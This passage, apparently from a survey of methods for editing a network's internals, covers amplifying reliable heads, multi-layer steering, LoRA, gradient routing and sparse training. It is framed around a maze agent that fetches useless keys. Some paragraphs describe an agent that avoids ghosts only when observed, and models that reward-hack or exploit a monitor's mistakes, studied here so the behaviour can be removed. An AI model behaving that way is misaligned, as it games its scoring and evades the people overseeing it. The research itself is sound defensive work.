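| 64 neurons, ranked once | 66% | 53% | 73% | 65% |
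| 64 neurons, refined | 89% | 87% | 98% | 98% |

Ernst and colleagues scored only the first token of each answer. But the correct answer varies from prompt to prompt, so the intervention could not have done this well just by making one word more likely.

The chosen neurons were spread over many layers, but the tasks did not require this. Changing 64 or more neurons in a single layer, a third of the way through the model, also worked. Spreading the changes across layers helped mainly when the researchers limited the intervention to fewer neurons.

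They also used the method to bring particular concepts into free-form answers, changing 256 neurons for each concept. Across 150 concepts that they could steer well, 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the interventions, although the concepts ranged from points of grammar to subject matter. Those neurons probably help express concepts in general, so their presence in an intervention is weak evidence of how the model represents any one concept.

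### Strengthening the parts that are already right

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can contain a reliable mechanism and still give the wrong answer. The study tested seven models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on finishing a line of code that needed one to four closing parentheses. Each number had its own token, so the model had to choose one of four tokens. Every model could close one or two parentheses, but all four sizes of GPT-2 scored 0% when the line needed four.

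The researchers measured which of the four tokens each attention head and feed-forward neuron favoured through its direct contribution to the output. Most were reliable on no more than one version of the task. But one head in CodeLlama-7b favoured the right token almost every time on all four versions, while the full model averaged 96% accuracy. Other components added support for wrong tokens and sometimes outweighed the reliable ones.

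Rai and colleagues therefore ranked the heads by reliability and multiplied the outputs of the best ones by between 1.1 and 2. Suppose the reliable heads add 3 to the preference for the right token and the faulty components subtract 4. The total is −1, so the model picks the wrong token. Multiplying the reliable heads' outputs by 1.5 makes the total 4.5 − 4 = 0.5, so the model picks the right one. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten of 1,200 heads raised accuracy on four parentheses from 0% to about 100%. Strengthening 60 heads brought every model to about 100% on every version, except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses.

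Multiplying a head's output strengthens whatever answer the head promotes on that input, whereas a steering vector pushes in the same direction on every input. This difference could help with the maze agent, but the agent would need heads that promote fetching the key only when a door is locked. Strengthening those heads could stop useless trips and preserve useful ones. On arithmetic, the method raised Pythia-6.9b's multiplication accuracy from 14% to 35%, but GPT-2 XL remained at 0% on addition.

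The parentheses results may also be unusually good because the prompts came from four templates in which only a number varied, so a head could succeed by recognizing the template without counting anything. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be less effective than it appeared on synthetic data.

Strengthening heads involved in a task did not always improve accuracy. In GPT-2 Medium, strengthening ten reliable heads gave about 100% accuracy, but also strengthening five heads that a circuit search had found at earlier token positions reduced it to 4%. Those five heads supply intermediate information, and amplifying it probably disrupted the components that use it. More than one set of heads could also work. In Pythia, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads brought accuracy to about 100%.

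The researchers checked for side effects with HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. Strengthening 20 heads raised Llama2-7b's score from 11.6% to 17.1% and changed the scores of CodeLlama and Pythia by less than one percentage point. Strengthening up to 60 heads lowered the scores of CodeLlama and Pythia by 1 to 1.5 percentage points. This drop is only about two problems, so it is weak evidence that strengthening more heads does more harm.

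### Steering many layers and low-rank fine-tuning

Steering more layers does not always give more control. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) includes two examples. In Llama, steering all 32 layers raised the probability of the wanted answer from 0% to 100%, while steering the best three layers raised it only to 53%. In another model, Aya, steering all 32 layers left it at 7%, but steering layers 14, 16 and 18 raised it to 89%. These are individual examples, so they don't show how common either result is.

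*The Assistant Axis* (2026) tested limiting how far a model's internal states could move away from its usual assistant persona. Intervening on 8 layers in Qwen (12.5% of its layers) and 16 in Llama 3.3 70B (20%) gave the best balance between reducing harmful answers and preserving general ability, compared with both narrower and wider ranges of layers.

Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, usually acts on many layers. In each, it replaces a weight matrix W with

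W′ = W + BA

where A reads r quantities from the input and B writes r directions to the output. With r = 16, changing a matrix of 4,096 rows and columns takes 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) treats an activation edit as a LoRA update with r = 1, constrained to a single direction. As with ROME's edits, the size of BA's effect depends on the input, so LoRA can learn a condition, such as whether a door is locked, if the training examples teach it.

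With few training examples, LoRA may do worse than steering. In *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B was less truthful with LoRA than with a steering method, and it lost more of its other abilities. LoRA could change only the matrices that determine which tokens attention heads attend to, so the experiment did not test fine-tuning in general. In AxBench, LoRA had clearly beaten difference-of-means steering.

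The more places an intervention changes, the less its success reveals about the original mechanism. Edits trained at randomly chosen attention heads have made a model more truthful, and an optimizer with access to every layer has far more ways to produce a behaviour. An operator can learn more from a wide intervention that works by removing sites until it fails, then training edits at equal numbers of random sites for comparison.

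Intervening in many places can also disturb more of what the model does, and testing may miss the damage. *How Far Can You Steer?* found that, even with ordinary steering vectors, settings chosen to protect a list of abilities could harm abilities not on the list.

### Training a function into a removable part

Gradient routing controls where a network learns something by blocking some of the weight changes that each training example would otherwise cause. In its simplest form, the update is

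θ_new = θ − η(m × g)

where θ is a weight, g is the rate at which the error rises with that weight, η is the learning rate and m is 1 if this example may change this weight and 0 if it may not. After training, developers can delete the part that learned the unwanted behaviour.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, tested this on an agent much like the maze agent. It was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost in a 5-by-5 grid. The reward system could identify in only some episodes which square the agent reached, and the agent could see which squares were observed. With ordinary training, the agent learned to avoid observed ghosts but go to nearby unobserved ones.

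The routed agent had one module for each kind of square. When the researchers knew which square the agent had reached, they updated only the matching module and trained a gate to select it. In other episodes, they updated the whole network. After training, they used only the diamond module. When the researchers observed 5% of squares, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much observation. This result is the most direct evidence here that developers can separate two decisions by design, although the network was small and the researchers had built the two modules into it.

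*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in how developers score it. A monitor flags suspicious runs, and developers can either penalize them or confine what the model learns from them to a separate part of the network. Penalties can teach the model to exploit the monitor's mistakes. Routing may make learning less effective, and the paper reports that it can also fail to remove the hacking.

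Most other tests concern knowledge. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Wikipedia and confined biology to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer. Articles labelled as biology could change only those parts. The researchers switched those parts off for some of the other articles so that the rest of the network learned to work without them.

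Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended this to four removable modules in one model, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting a module had about the same effect as training a separate model without that subject's data. Switching on all four at once also worked, although the researchers had never trained the model that way.

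An operator cannot go back and route an existing model's original training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a possible workaround for mixture-of-experts models. The method freezes the shared weights, trains chosen experts on hazardous text, and trains the original experts on general text with the chosen ones switched off. This is meant to make the hazardous knowledge in the original experts decay, so that developers can then remove the chosen experts.

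### Whether the function also forms elsewhere

Routing controls which examples change which weights, but it cannot prevent the rest of the network from learning the same function from other examples. Cloud and colleagues found that a network trained to compress only some handwritten digits could also compress the others well enough to reconstruct them. To keep 0–4 and 5–9 in different halves of the compressed code, they combined routing with a penalty on large values in the code. A new decoder trained on the half meant for 5–9 could not reconstruct 0–4.

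Missing labels are another way for a function to form elsewhere. Shilov and colleagues measured this leakage in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish confined to a removable part. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish part, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was

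965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

Leakage was low because the unlabelled Spanish text still mostly changed the Spanish part. Once that part handles Spanish well, it reduces the error on new Spanish text and leaves less for other weights to learn. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

Roland and colleagues found the same advantage when they removed half of the labels. They measured what share of an ordinary model's training would be needed to match each model's performance on the removed subjects. The share was 60% for their method and 85% for a model trained without the labelled examples. General text teaches a model much of what it needs to predict a specialist article, so the 60% figure does not mean that most of the specialist knowledge remained.

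Retraining is a harder test of whether a function has been removed. Shilov and colleagues retrained their models on biology until they matched a model that had never had biology removed. A model that had unlearned biology after training needed 13 million biology tokens to get there, while the routed model needed 92 million, the same as a model trained without biology or related subjects.

Deleting a part can also remove more than developers intended. In Cloud and colleagues' largest model, deleting the part meant for virology raised the error on general text even more than on virology text. Brief further training repaired most of the general damage but left a larger deficit in virology.

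The best test for the maze agent would include a comparison agent trained without any episodes in which an agent collected a useless key. Developers would train a second agent with those episodes routed to a module, then delete the module. If the second agent still collects more useless keys than the comparison agent, or relearns the habit faster, some of the habit formed outside the module. If both agents collect useless keys equally often, the habit probably comes from learning to fetch useful keys, and better routing would not remove it.

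### Networks with few connections

Weight-sparse training makes functions more local without specifying where each one should go. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every update. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

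On 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. The model could still do a task when the researchers replaced everything outside its circuit with average values, but ablating the circuit severely impaired performance. One circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. This average falls as the text gets longer, so two open brackets give 0.4 among five tokens but only 0.1 among 20. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

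They also made a preliminary attempt to use sparse models to edit ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model together with a translation between its internal states and those of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a string with the other type.

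It is uncertain how faithfully these small circuits describe the whole model. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicated the main results but presented evidence that the extracted circuits differ from the model's real computation. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained models with about 416 million weights, up to 90% of them zero, and found that conclusions about circuits depended on the extraction method. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence for weight editing, since it could explain many individual nonzero weights, far more than in ordinary models.

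All these methods remain far from the scale of leading models.

| Method | Largest scale tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing, Cloud and colleagues | 0.7 billion parameters | Deletion damages general ability until further training repairs it |
| Gradient masking, Shilov and colleagues | 254 million parameters | About 5–6% more training compute for the same general ability |
| Removable modules, Roland and colleagues | 5 billion parameters | Slight loss of general ability, and up to 10% more active feed-forward parameters |
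| Weight-sparse training, Gao and colleagues | Tens of millions of nonzero weights while circuits stayed interpretable | 100–1,000 times more compute for the same ability |

In July 2026, Roland and colleagues described their work as preliminary and noted that Anthropic had not applied it to its production models. They also did not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

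### When to widen, retrain or leave the network alone

Changes outside the network are usually cheaper and easier to reverse, so an operator should consider them first.

| Situation | What to try |
|---|---|
| A rule outside the model can recognize the unwanted action | Change the agent's permissions |
| The agent chooses correctly when instructed to | Change the prompt |
| Prompts fail, but some components reliably favour the right choice | Strengthen those components, starting with a few |
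| Steering works at several sites, but only weakly | Steer a small group of sites, and add more only while results on new mazes improve |
| The right choice depends on a condition the agent handles badly, and many examples are available | Use low-rank fine-tuning |
| Developers are training a new model and need to be able to remove a behaviour later | Use gradient routing, and compare the result with leaving out the data |

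In the maze, the environment could prevent the agent from picking up a key unless a door is locked. For an agent that sends email, the operator could require a person's approval before each message is sent. Such limits work however the network makes its decision. But they don't change the decision itself, so the maze agent might still waste moves walking to the key. They also require a reliable way to tell wanted actions from unwanted ones, and it is much harder to judge whether an email is merely unwise than to check whether a door is locked.
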